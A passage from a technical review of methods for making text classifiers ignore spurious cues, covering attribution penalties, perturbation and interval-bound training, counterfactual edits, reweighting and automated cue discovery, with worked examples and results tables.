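Their own figures suggest that the agreement score is insensitive to how well the model classifies clean reviews. When the share of cued training reviews rose from a quarter to three quarters, unguided BERT's score on clean reviews fell from 0.89 to 0.55, a near-total loss of the ability to classify them, but its SHAP agreement fell only from 0.59 to 0.54.

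The way the score is calculated helps explain this. An average IMDb review in the study has 33 marked tokens and 456 unmarked ones. Suppose 25 of the unmarked tokens are punctuation marks and the rest outrank the marked tokens half the time. Agreement is then 0.47 if the punctuation always outranks the marked tokens and 0.53 if it always ranks below them. A complete reversal in the importance of the punctuation cue would therefore change the score by only about 0.05, which random variation between runs could hide.

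The rank correlations in Ferreira and colleagues' study have a similar weakness. If one cue word in a 20-word sentence fell from first place to last, the correlation would drop by 0.2, and averaging over many sentences without the cue would shrink the drop further. The results are good evidence that attention guidance did not reorganise the classifier around the marked words, but weaker evidence that it left reliance on every cue unchanged.

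The planted-cue study applied the same kind of guidance to last-layer attention averaged over heads. In its flipped-cue tests, the guided models relied less on the punctuation, though BERT still followed it most of the time. Training can therefore reduce much of the guidance loss, but not all of it, without changing what the network uses. The effect may also be easier to see in that study because the planted cue was so strong, whereas the unguided SST-2 classifiers had no known cue of comparable strength to unlearn.

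### Tracking attributions during training

Attributions might still be useful as a warning during training. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) proposes tracking how they change between epochs. After each epoch, the method computes gradient-times-input scores for the same 500 held-out texts and ranks the words by absolute score. The drift $D_t$ is one minus the average rank correlation between epochs $t-1$ and $t$. The "reasoning stabilization point" is the first epoch $t$ where the average of $D_t$ and $D_{t+1}$ is no higher than the median drift of the whole run. Dhayalkar recommends using this point to help decide when to stop training and which version of the classifier to keep.

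The tests covered DistilBERT and MiniLM, two small transformers, on film-review sentences and on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Every run lasted five epochs and reached the stabilisation point at epoch 3, after which accuracy rose by at most about two points.

The definition largely guarantees this result. Five epochs give four drift values, so the median is the average of the middle two. If drift falls steadily, those are $D_3$ and $D_4$, and the rule is always satisfied at epoch 3. Drifts of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 put the point there, but so do drifts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, even though the rankings are still changing greatly. The consistent timing is therefore no evidence that the rankings stabilize at that stage.

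In a second experiment, Dhayalkar placed a label-specific token at the start of 80% of the training texts and measured its share of the total attribution. In the run presented as representative, this share peaked near the point where attributions stabilised, while accuracy on clean validation texts remained high. Dhayalkar takes this as a sign that attributions can reveal reliance on a shortcut even when accuracy does not. But it also means that stopping when attributions stabilise, as the paper recommends, may mean stopping just when the token receives the most attribution.

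The paper includes no flipped-cue test, so it does not show how closely the token's share of attribution matched the model's actual reliance on it. Accuracy partly revealed the problem, since the best accuracy on clean texts was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than in the runs without planted tokens, but a developer with only the cued training data would have nothing to compare it with. Drift alone does not identify a cue either, and the experiment could measure the token's share only because the experimenter knew which token to look for.

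In ordinary training, no loss acts on the attributions, so a growing share for a known cue is a reasonable warning. If evidence-guided training acts on the same attribution that the developer tracks, the loss pushes the cue's share down and holds the rankings near a fixed target, whether or not the classifier relies on the cue any less. *You shouldn't trust me* (2020) reports models that were trained to show low attribution on a sensitive feature without becoming fairer with respect to it. A developer who uses guidance should therefore track an attribution that the loss does not guide and, for any cue that can be named, run a flipped-cue test on each saved version of the classifier. The test needs only predictions, which take less computation than the gradients needed to measure drift on the same number of texts.

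## Why insensitivity at the training examples may not hold elsewhere

An attribution can describe a classifier accurately at every training example and still miss its reliance on a spurious cue. The input gradient measures only how the output responds to tiny changes around one input. Even if the gradient with respect to the cue is zero at every training example, the output can still change as the cue varies between those examples.

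Let $t$ be the strength of a cue, which is 0 in some training examples and 1 in the others, and suppose the output depends on it as

$$f(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3, \qquad f'(t) = 6t(1-t)$$

The slope is zero at both values of $t$, so an input gradient penalty is zero too. Yet changing the cue from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, and the whole rise happens between the training examples, where the slope reaches 1.5. Saturation can hide a large effect in a similar way, but here the penalty itself favors a network that is flat at the training examples.

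### A boundary that is vertical only near the data

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) fitted a small network to labelled points in a plane. They wanted it to ignore the vertical coordinate, so the decision boundary should have been vertical. With the 2017 gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was almost vertical at every training point but curved overall, so moving a point straight up or down could still change its predicted label. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

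A standard bound explains why smoothness helps. If the slope is zero at a training example and changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, then moving a distance $d$ away changes the output by at most $Md^2/2$. In the example above, $M$ is 6 and every value of $t$ between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of a training example. At a distance of 0.5, the bound is 0.75 and the actual change is 0.5. Weight decay lowers $M$. Training on altered copies of each example lowers $d$ instead, because fewer inputs are then far from a training example.

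### Two theorems with a Gaussian process prior

Heo and colleagues tried to make this argument precise for a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. Fitting it to data gives the average of the functions that agree with the data. There are two features, and $x_2$ is the cue. Before any data, the correlation between the outputs at inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$ is

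$$k(x,\tilde x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_1-\tilde x_1)^2}{2\theta_1^2}-\frac{(x_2-\tilde x_2)^2}{2\theta_2^2}\right)$$

The length scales $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ set how far an input has to move before the output changes much. They are unknown, and each $1/\theta^2$ has a gamma distribution with mean $a/b$. A small $a/b$ therefore favors smooth functions.

Theorem 1, which is about gradient penalties, assumes that the fitted function's derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero at every training point. Under this assumption, moving the cue by $\delta$ changes the function by at least an amount proportional to $\delta\,a/b$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the position. The change can be small everywhere only if $a/b$ is small. Giving the cue its own, longer length scale would solve the problem, but weight decay in a neural network smooths the response to all inputs.

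Taken literally, the theorem cannot hold for every set of labels. The fitted function is linear in the labels, so reversing the sign of every label also reverses the sign of the change, and the change cannot stay above a positive minimum in both cases. The proof also uses approximations, such as $\delta$ being much smaller than the distance to the training points. The theorem supports the intuition behind the curved boundary but does not prove that a penalised function must vary with the cue.

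Theorem 2 gives an upper limit for training against perturbations, which means altering the cue and requiring the same answer:

$$\big|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\big| \le 2C\,\frac{a}{b}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance in the cue's direction between a possible input and its nearest training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the function's largest value. $C$ measures how well training has covered the possible inputs. It is the largest distance, again in the cue's direction, from any input to the nearest one with low loss. With $a/b = 1$, $\delta_{\max} = 2$ and $f_{\max} = 1$, a $C$ of 0.5 gives a limit of 2, which is useless for an output between 0 and 1, while a $C$ of 0.05 gives 0.2. Smoothness still helps, but better coverage can now lower the limit too. The theorem does not guarantee that training will achieve that coverage.

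### What smoothness costs

Heo and colleagues also considered a two-layer ReLU network whose gradients with respect to the masked inputs are zero at the training examples. The possible change in output grows with the distance from a training example and with the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay reduces.

Their measurements on digit images show that the gradient penalty can also shrink the response to real evidence. With the penalty, the typical gradient on the masked pixels was only 0.0023, compared with 6.7 for a network trained with interval bounds, one of the perturbation methods. But the masked gradient was 0.26 times the gradient on the digit itself with the penalty, and only 0.05 times with interval bounds. Dividing the figures gives a gradient on the digit of roughly 0.01 for the penalised network and more than 100 for the other, so the penalised network had become flat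 almost everywhere. On photographs of six kinds of animal, the penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%.

Ghitu and colleagues found another sign that weight decay accounts for much of the benefit. When they reduced the share of training images that had masks and kept weight decay fixed, worst-group accuracy hardly changed for any method that used weight decay. If the masks had provided most of the benefit, removing many of them should have lowered accuracy more.

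### Altering the masked inputs and keeping the answer

Heo and colleagues use the mask to decide which inputs to alter. The network then has to give the correct label for the altered example as well:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha\max_{|\epsilon_i|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\big)$$

The vector $\epsilon$ holds the alterations, and multiplying it entry by entry with the mask $m$ leaves the unmasked inputs unchanged. The number $\kappa$ limits how far each masked input can move, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the added loss. The true maximum is too hard to compute for most networks, so they tried three approximations.

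The simplest adds random noise to the masked inputs and averages the loss over several draws.

A worst-case search looks for the most harmful alteration:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the masked inputs.
2. Move each masked input a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring back any input that has moved by more than $\kappa$.
4. Repeat the steps, seven times in most of the experiments, and train on the result.

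Interval bounds cover all the alterations at once. Each masked input becomes an interval from $x_i-\kappa$ to $x_i+\kappa$, and the program computes the lowest and highest value each unit can take, layer by layer. It then combines the lowest score for the correct label with the highest scores for the others and computes the cross-entropy for this worst case.

The logistic classifier has one feature for "brilliant" and one for "Spielberg", both equal to 1, and only the name is masked. With $\kappa = 1$, the name's feature can be anything from 0 to 2. Weights (1, 2) then give scores from 1 to 5 and a worst-case loss of 0.31, while weights (3, 0) always give a score of 3 and a loss of 0.05. If the name's feature instead receives random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average loss with weights (1, 2) is 0.18, so noise also favours weights (3, 0), but less strongly.

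The bounds are exact here because the classifier is linear. In a deep network they can be much too wide, because interval arithmetic treats units as independent even when they are related. Suppose two units both equal $x$, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but if $x$ lies between 0 and 2, the calculated interval is −2 to 2. Such errors build up over the layers. Heo and colleagues recommend interval bounds only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

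None of the three methods needs second derivatives. On skin images, training with interval bounds took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as the gradient penalty at 2.3. The worst-case search took 4.9 times as long.

### Ninety copies of the label

Noise becomes less effective when many inputs carry the same cue. In Proposition 1, Heo and colleagues consider a linear model with $D$ irrelevant inputs, each an exact copy of the label $y$, and one relevant input, which equals $y$ plus some natural variation with variance $1/K$. They add noise of variance 1 to the irrelevant inputs. The fitted weights are

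$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{(each)}, \qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D+K}$$

With $K = 10$ and a single irrelevant input, the relevant input gets a weight of 0.91. With 90 irrelevant inputs, its weight is only 0.1, and the copies share the other 0.9. Together, the copies are still the better guide to the label because their independent noise averages out. The mean of 90 noisy copies has a noise variance of 1/90, or about 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the relevant input.

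Heo and colleagues take this as a reason to combine perturbations with a gradient penalty, but in this model the penalty has the same weakness. With squared error, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ raises the expected loss by exactly $\sigma^2\sum_d w_d^2$, summed over the masked inputs. Since the gradient of a linear model is its weights, this is an input gradient penalty with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. Stronger noise therefore helps as much as a larger penalty weight, and at $\sigma^2 = 100$ the relevant input's weight rises to 0.92. A worst-case search works better because it can push all 90 copies in the same direction, so the shifts add up. In a nonlinear network, however, the search may fail to find the worst direction among so many inputs.

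### Results on images

All of the main experiments in the paper used images:

- In a harder version of Decoy MNIST, a decoy fills half of the image, and every pixel in it gives away the label. In testing, the decoy points to a wrong label.
- The plant images show healthy and infected leaves, with a mask on the background. The test images have a plain background.
- The skin images show cancerous and harmless lesions. Half of the harmless ones have a coloured patch beside them, which the mask covers.

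Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent. The groups are the labels, except in the skin images, where they also depend on the patch.

| | Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| Random noise | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
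| Worst-case search | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 / 47.6 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.1 / 64.2 |
| Worst-case search and penalty | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and penalty | 96.9 / 95.0 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

Combining the methods helped most on Decoy MNIST, where each method alone left worst-group accuracy at about 50% or below. The test flips the cue, so the gain is good evidence that the model relies less on the decoy. But Heo and colleagues also chose the settings on flipped images, which developers usually don't have. On the plant images, worst-case search did slightly better alone than with the penalty. The skin results come from three runs and vary by several points, so the ranking there is uncertain.

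On Decoy MNIST, the worst-case search reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.4% with a perturbation size of $\kappa = 3$, but only 13.6% with $\kappa = 0.1$, which was little better than ordinary training.

When Heo and colleagues removed the cue from the skin images by painting over the coloured patches with the average colour, accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with worst-case search and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with interval bounds. The correct labels had not changed, so both networks still relied on the patches. Heo and colleagues think that the search sometimes misses the worst alteration, whereas the bounds include every alteration within $\kappa$. Painting over a patch may also be a larger change than $\kappa$ allowed.

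### From pixels to words

A pixel can become slightly darker, but the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a token, which can move an embedding a long way. In the cubic example, $t = 0$ could stand for "Seagal" and $t = 1$ for "Spielberg". No text lies between them, so the slope between them is harmless in itself. The difference in output between the two names does matter, but it cannot be determined from the gradients at those names.

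This also undermines the usual reason for expecting a gradient loss to work. Teney and colleagues justify gradient supervision by assuming that the original and edited examples lie close enough together for the first derivative to describe the whole change. That was reasonable for their review classifier because it averaged the word embeddings. Replacing one word in a 200-word review moves the average by 1/200 of the distance between the two words' embeddings. A transformer receives each embedding separately, so the input at that position moves the full distance.

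Perturbing the embeddings is possible but wasteful. If the embeddings of two names differ by 0.2 in the entry where they differ most, $\kappa$ must be at least 0.2 to include the swap. With 768 entries, the allowed region then has corners $0.2\sqrt{768} \approx 5.5$ away from the original embedding, and almost none of the region corresponds to a word. Training the network to keep its answer there may use up capacity for no benefit.

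Swapping the words themselves makes more sense. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) proposes three ways of doing this with a list of identity terms: hide the terms, add copies of the texts with other terms substituted, or penalise the difference in logits between the original and the copy. The last two closely resemble perturbation training on masked inputs, and they directly target the model's reliance on the terms. Both assume that the swap leaves the correct label unchanged, which is a safer assumption for a director's name than for the target of an insult.

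A program can try every replacement for a single word if the list of replacements is short, but a comment with three such words and 25 possible values for each has 15,625 versions. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (2021) notes that developers can rarely list all possible changes to a text, and therefore combines word changes with perturbations of the embeddings.

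Interval bounds can cover all the combinations in one calculation. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) starts from intervals that contain the embeddings of every allowed replacement and propagates them through the network. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the idea to synonyms and typing errors. On film reviews and news, training with the bounds gave the highest accuracy when the test tried every allowed substitution, and worst-case search was weaker than it had seemed. Both papers aim to train the classifier to withstand small changes to any word, not to ignore a known cue. The method also fails on current networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not obtain a result for BERT because the bounds widen exponentially with depth.

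### Comparisons on text

In the text experiment closest to the work on images, Ghitu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on reviews after putting "spielberg" at the start of every positive one and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In each test review, they inserted one of the two words, chosen at random, at a random place. All the remedies in the table penalise the input gradient, but the last three do so on altered copies of the text.

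| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient penalty on the original text | 71.4 | 64.7 |
| Any words replaced at random | 74.0 | 68.6 |
| Cue words swapped at random | 78.2 | 74.0 |
| Cue words swapped by worst-case search | 86.8 | 83.0 |

The worst-case search takes each cue word in turn, tries replacements from a list of known spurious words, and keeps the replacement that gives the largest gradient. This raised average accuracy by 15 points over the plain penalty, so checking more than one version of the text helped. The worst-group figures are less certain, with standard deviations of up to 25 points.

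The theory behind the method does not fully carry over from images to text. For images, Ghitu and colleagues argue that if the gradient stays small throughout a region, the output cannot change much within it. But they check the gradient for text only at actual words. The cubic function would pass this check because its slope is zero at both names, even though its output changes completely from one to the other.

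The experiment also omits two obvious alternatives. Deleting the first word would restore the original reviews. Adding a copy of each review with the other name and the same label would make both names equally common in positive and negative reviews, so using the names would no longer help the classifier reduce the cross-entropy. Either might do better than 86.8% with less computation.

Two of the studies of toxic language compared a penalty with removing or replacing the listed words, but neither penalised the ordinary input gradient. Liu and Avci used integrated gradients and *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* used occlusion, both of which already account for large changes to the input. On posts from Gab, plain occlusion and word removal had similar F1 scores but led to different errors. The model trained with the occlusion penalty found 69.7% of the hateful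 posts, compared with 60.1% for word removal, but only 60.6% of the posts it flagged were hateful, compared with 67.6% for word removal.

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows that replacing words during training can change what a classifier learns. It replaced increasing numbers of the words that people had marked as evidence with random words. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on data from the same source but fell more on data from other sources, as one would expect if the classifiers had come to rely on words that predict the label only in the original source. Replacing the unmarked words instead is the text version of adding noise to masked inputs, but this study did not compare it with a gradient penalty either.

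No text study appears to have compared a gradient penalty, deletion and swapped copies using the same transformer and the same marked cues. Teney and colleagues came close, but they used edited reviews instead of marked cues and a classifier that was not a transformer.

Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, trained RoBERTa on three collections of texts and tested it on a fourth. One version penalised the squared gradient-times-input scores of the highest-scoring quarter of tokens in each text. Another replaced tokens with suggestions from a language model and pulled the summary vectors of the original and altered texts together. When the new data were Twitter posts, the difference in F1 between familiar and new data was 0.244 with the penalty and 0.260 with the replacements.

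That is only about 1.2 times the standard error over eight runs, so it could be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven, because the penalty acted on high-scoring tokens and the replacements on random ones. When Harkare and colleagues replaced the high-scoring tokens and kept the penalty, the difference stayed at 0.244. Nobody had marked any cues, and a hashtag can score high just as a word of praise can, so the result is weak evidence about which method works better on a word known to mislead.

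## Cues that the marks miss, and how other remedies compare

An input gradient penalty acts only on the words in its mask, so it does not reduce a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue that nobody listed. Evidence-guided training can reduce that reliance if it gives every unmarked word a target of zero, but not when the cue lies inside a marked span.

### When a second word carries the same cue

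Suppose half of the training reviews are positive. "Spielberg" appears in every positive review and in no negative one. "Steven" appears in 98% of the positive reviews and 2% of the negative ones, and "brilliant" in 80% and 20%. Among reviews with the same label, the words occur independently. A linear classifier counts each word as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and predicts "positive" if the weighted sum is above zero. Training minimises the mean squared error between this sum and the label (+1 or −1), plus $\lambda w^2$, where $w$ is the weight on "Spielberg". The best value is

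$$w = \frac{0.075}{0.075+\lambda}$$

Here 0.075 is the lowest error possible using only the other two words, and it is small because "Steven" predicts the label nearly as well as "Spielberg" does. In the flipped-cue test, both names appear with the opposite label, while "brilliant" keeps its meaning.

| | Weight on "brilliant" | "Spielberg" | "Steven" | Ordinary test | Flipped-cue test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
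| No penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 98% | 2% |
| Very large $\lambda$ | 0.07 | 0 | 0.92 | 98% | 2% |
| Very large $\lambda$, both names penalised | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty reduces the squared weight on the masked word from 1 to 0.005, but the weight moves to "Steven", and the predicted label changes in only 2% of reviews. Deleting "Spielberg" from every text would give the weights in the third row, so deletion has the same weakness.

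A removal test can miss the problem too. At $\lambda = 1$, removing "Spielberg" alone changes the sum by 0.14, compared with 2 before the penalty. Removing both names changes it by 1.85. A test of reliance therefore has to remove the whole cue, including words that nobody penalised. In real reviews, these could include film titles, actors' names and words typical of a genre. Rieger and colleagues had the same difficulty outside text, where hiding a defendant's race from a network barely changed its unequal error rates.

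### Cues inside the evidence, and annotators who disagree

An annotator who highlights "brilliant Spielberg film" marks the director's name as evidence. If the attention target is divided evenly among the marked words, a third of it goes to the name. The contrast constraint of Zaidan and colleagues has a similar flaw, because it requires the marked words to have enough total weight, but that weight need not be on "brilliant". If the name predicts the label better than "brilliant" does, training may put most of the weight on the name.

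How often a cue falls inside a marked span depends partly on how much people mark. Marked spans cover 46% of the words in the film-review sentences of SST, so a cue placed at random would have almost an even chance of falling inside one. In the longer IMDb reviews that Herrewijnen and colleagues used, they cover about 7% of the tokens. Sparse marks include fewer cues but leave out more evidence, which then gets a target of zero.

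Using several annotators can help if only one of them marks the cue. Suppose the first marks "brilliant", the second "truly brilliant" and the third "brilliant Spielberg film". Keeping every word that anyone marked gives "Spielberg" a quarter of the target, and averaging the marks gives it a sixth. Keeping only the words that all three marked removes it, but can also drop real evidence, as with "not worth seeing". None of these rules helps when annotators share the mistake, for example if they all regard a group's name as part of what makes a comment toxic.

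People sometimes mark different evidence because they disagree about the label. In *ER-TEST*'s annotation experiment, the overlap between people's marks was 0.78 when they knew the correct label and 0.66 when they had to choose it themselves. These figures exclude people who submitted empty or careless answers.

### Whether attributions help people find unknown cues

A developer could try to complete the list by checking a classifier's attributions for words that should not matter. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in one class. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the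 class where it had been planted, and as normal if the share was below 10% for all three cues.

When the tester knew the cue and looked at images that contained it, attributions revealed the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. On images without the cue, the attributions of faulty and normal networks were too similar to tell the networks apart reliably. Attributions also highlighted a planted cue in networks that did not rely on it.

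Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw attributions, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and the rest saw only the predictions. No explanation helped participants detect the faulty classifiers if they did not know which cues to look for. If they did know, only concept activation helped, and only for visible cues. Concept activation, one of the two other kinds of explanation, measures how much the output depends on a concept the user has defined.

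An additional problem with text is that many cues are rare. If a cue occurs in 1% of texts, someone who reads the attributions for 50 random texts has only a 39% chance of seeing it, and may not recognise it even if they do. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 study of text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, which found that the usefulness of an attribution method depended on the task, the cue and the dataset.

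*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Like the earlier tests, its scores compare explanations from networks with and without the fault. A difference shows that the explanations contain useful information, but a developer with a single suspect classifier has no faultless one to compare it with.

### What an hour of marking buys

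Marking evidence also takes time that annotators could spend labelling more examples. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, 178 crowdworkers took an average of 141 seconds to label a film-review sentence, 110 seconds to mark the evidence for a label they were given, and 263 seconds to do both. Doing both took almost twice as long as labelling alone, as Zaidan and colleagues had found for most of their annotators on full reviews. The times probably include overhead, such as reading the instructions, because more than two minutes is a long time to judge one short sentence.

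The study converts these times into 77 labels, 98 sets of marks or 42 of both per hour. These counts are about three times what one person could do at the measured speed, but the ratios between them are right. When training started with 1,000 labelled sentences, spending up to five hours marking them improved accuracy on new datasets more than spending the same time labelling new sentences. After that the benefit levelled off, perhaps because there was little left to mark. At 98 sentences an hour, annotators would finish all 1,000 in about ten hours. With more annotation time, adding new sentences with both labels and marks worked better than adding a larger number with labels only.

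This suggests that marking is a good use of limited annotation effort, although the study had no control with random marks. Writing a short list of misleading words takes even less effort, if someone already knows which words to include.

### Edited pairs

Counterfactually edited data can weaken cues that nobody has named. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to change a text's label with as few edits as possible. If 92 of 100 sentences that mention Spielberg are positive, and crowdworkers reverse the sentiment of each but keep the name, they add 92 negative sentences and 8 positive ones. The name then occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative sentences and no longer predicts the label. The same happens to "Steven", the film's title and every other word the crowdworkers leave in place,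 so near-copies of a cue need no special treatment.

Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on original texts did badly on edited ones, and vice versa, while training on both worked well on both. When Teney and colleagues added these edited reviews to their training data, accuracy on edited texts rose far more than it did when they then added gradient supervision. This evidence comes closest to a direct comparison between training on edited texts and a loss on attributions, though Teney and colleagues' classifier ignored word order.

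The method requires someone to write a new version of each text, which is presumably slower than marking the original. It also treats anything the editors leave unchanged as irrelevant. If they change "brilliant and moving" to "dull but moving", "moving" becomes equally common under both labels, although it is praise. Editors can also introduce new cues, for example by inserting "not" whenever they make a review negative.

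### Reweighting features and examples

The method in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) needs no marks or edited texts, and no group labels for the training data. Zhou and Zhu first fine-tune BERT with an extra loss that makes the 128 or 150 numbers in its last layer, which they call features, as independent of one another as possible. They then freeze the rest of the network and retrain the last layer with two changes.

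The first change gives more weight to examples that the original classifier got wrong, on the assumption that a spurious cue misled it. If it classified 950 positive reviews correctly and 50 incorrectly, each of the 50 gets 19 times the weight of each of the 950. This works only if the classifier makes enough mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava left a related method out of their tests on toxic comments because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the examples.

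The second change rewards features that are both necessary and sufficient for the prediction. A standard lower bound on the probability of this is

$$P(y \mid \text{feature kept}) - P(y \mid \text{feature removed})$$

If removing a feature lowers the probability of the label from 0.95 to 0.40, the bound is 0.55. If removal has no effect, the bound is 0. The formula printed in the paper instead subtracts the probability of a different label after removal, which gives 0.35 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. The second value cannot be a lower bound on necessity, because a feature with no effect is not necessary. The printed formula may be a misprint. But even the correct formula measures how much the classifier relies on a feature, not whether the feature makes the label correct, so a strong spurious feature would also score high. Any information about which features are spurious has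 to come from the reweighting.

The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent. The Yelp data contain a planted style cue. Text in which a language model imitates Hemingway tends to have low ratings, and text in which it imitates Shakespeare tends to have high ones. The beer review task is to predict the rating for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), and the cue is whether the text also discusses appearance or aroma.

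| | Toxic comments | Sentence pairs | Yelp, author's style | Beer reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 92.6 / 57.4 | 82.4 / 67.9 | 92.0 / 85.0 | 95.4 / 90.0 |
| Misclassified examples reweighted (AFR) | 89.8 / 68.7 | 81.4 / 73.4 | 92.1 / 85.4 | 95.1 / 92.0 |
| Zhou and Zhu's method | 90.0 / 70.7 | 80.7 / 75.2 | 92.6 / 88.7 | 95.3 / 93.0 |

AFR, an earlier method that reweights examples and retrains only the last layer, already gave most of the gain on the two natural datasets. On toxic comments, the new method also slightly beat Group-DRO and DFR, two methods that use group labels (70.7% against 69.9% and 70.1%). Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. On the Yelp data, making the features independent raised worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points on its own, more than either of the other components did.

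The Yelp result matters most for the comparison with masks because style is spread across word choice and sentence structure, so it can't be penalised by marking a few words. For beer reviews, Zhou and Zhu also report that SHAP attributions on the cue's words fell to about an eighth of their value under ordinary training. Training did not directly penalise those attributions, but the averages cover only the cue's words, so a classifier whose attributions shrank for every word could show the same drop.

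### Having a program find the cues

The pipeline of Ravuru and Srivastava replaces the human list with a generated one:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A program runs the code on the training data and keeps patterns that go with a label in two separate parts of the data.
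3. The pipeline tests whether the classifier relies on each pattern. It first checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on texts where that label is wrong, and then edits the pattern out and measures the change in output.
4. The confirmed patterns divide the training texts into groups by pattern and label. Retraining on groups of equal size weakens the link between the two.

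The third step measures the model's behaviour on altered texts, which reading attributions cannot do. It also helps to separate cues from evidence. On two sets of film reviews, the second step produced strong associations with ordinary words of praise and criticism. The editing test showed that BERT relied on none of the 13 that could be checked, since its output barely changed when other wording with the same sentiment replaced them. A person checked 100 accepted edits from the pipeline and judged that 94 kept the correct label.

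Ravuru and Srivastava compared four ways of finding cues in toxic comments to test whether searching for patterns was worth the effort. After using each method, they retrained BERT's last layer on groups of equal size.

| How the cues were found | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| No remedy | 59.0 | 92.6 |
| Single words most associated with a label | 64.8 | 90.4 |
| The same, with the statistical checks | 68.2 | 90.5 |
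| Language model's suggestions, unchecked | 65.1 | 89.7 |
| Full pipeline | 71.8 | 91.0 |

The ten single words with the strongest associations were all insults, which are real evidence of toxicity. The pipeline found patterns for six of the eight identity groups and missed "male" and "female". Its result is close to the 70.1% that an earlier study obtained with groups labelled by hand.

The pipeline's advantage did not hold for every remedy. Product of experts trains the classifier alongside a simple model that uses only the cues, so that the classifier learns what the cues cannot explain. With this method, the single words gave 69.3% and the pipeline's patterns gave 66.0%. The pipeline's version was better on harmless comments about all eight identities and worse on toxic ones, as expected if it suppressed the identity terms too strongly. The ranking of the remedies reversed on sentence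 pairs, where a version of product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, while retraining the last layer did not help.

The pipeline requires no human marks or group labels, but it needs capable language models and a cue that can be expressed in a line of code, so it would miss the imitation of Hemingway. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), which studies image features, suggests that identifying a cue correctly may not be enough. Some methods use a language model to name the cue and then remove the matching direction from the features. On datasets with several cues, these methods did worse than a plain linear classifier with no remedy, even when given the correct names. Removing several directions also removed information about the classes.

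Zhou and Zhu do not compare their method with an attribution penalty, and Ravuru and Srivastava's main results do not include one. Comparing scores across papers would be unreliable even on the same dataset. On toxic comments, for example, Zhou and Zhu list four groups, while Ravuru and Srivastava measure worst-group accuracy over sixteen.

### Written explanations as training data

Large language models can also learn from written explanations. A developer adds one to each training example, and the model learns to produce it along with the label. The ordinary text-prediction loss doesn't constrain attributions, so the model can learn to write a convincing explanation while a spurious cue still determines its answer.

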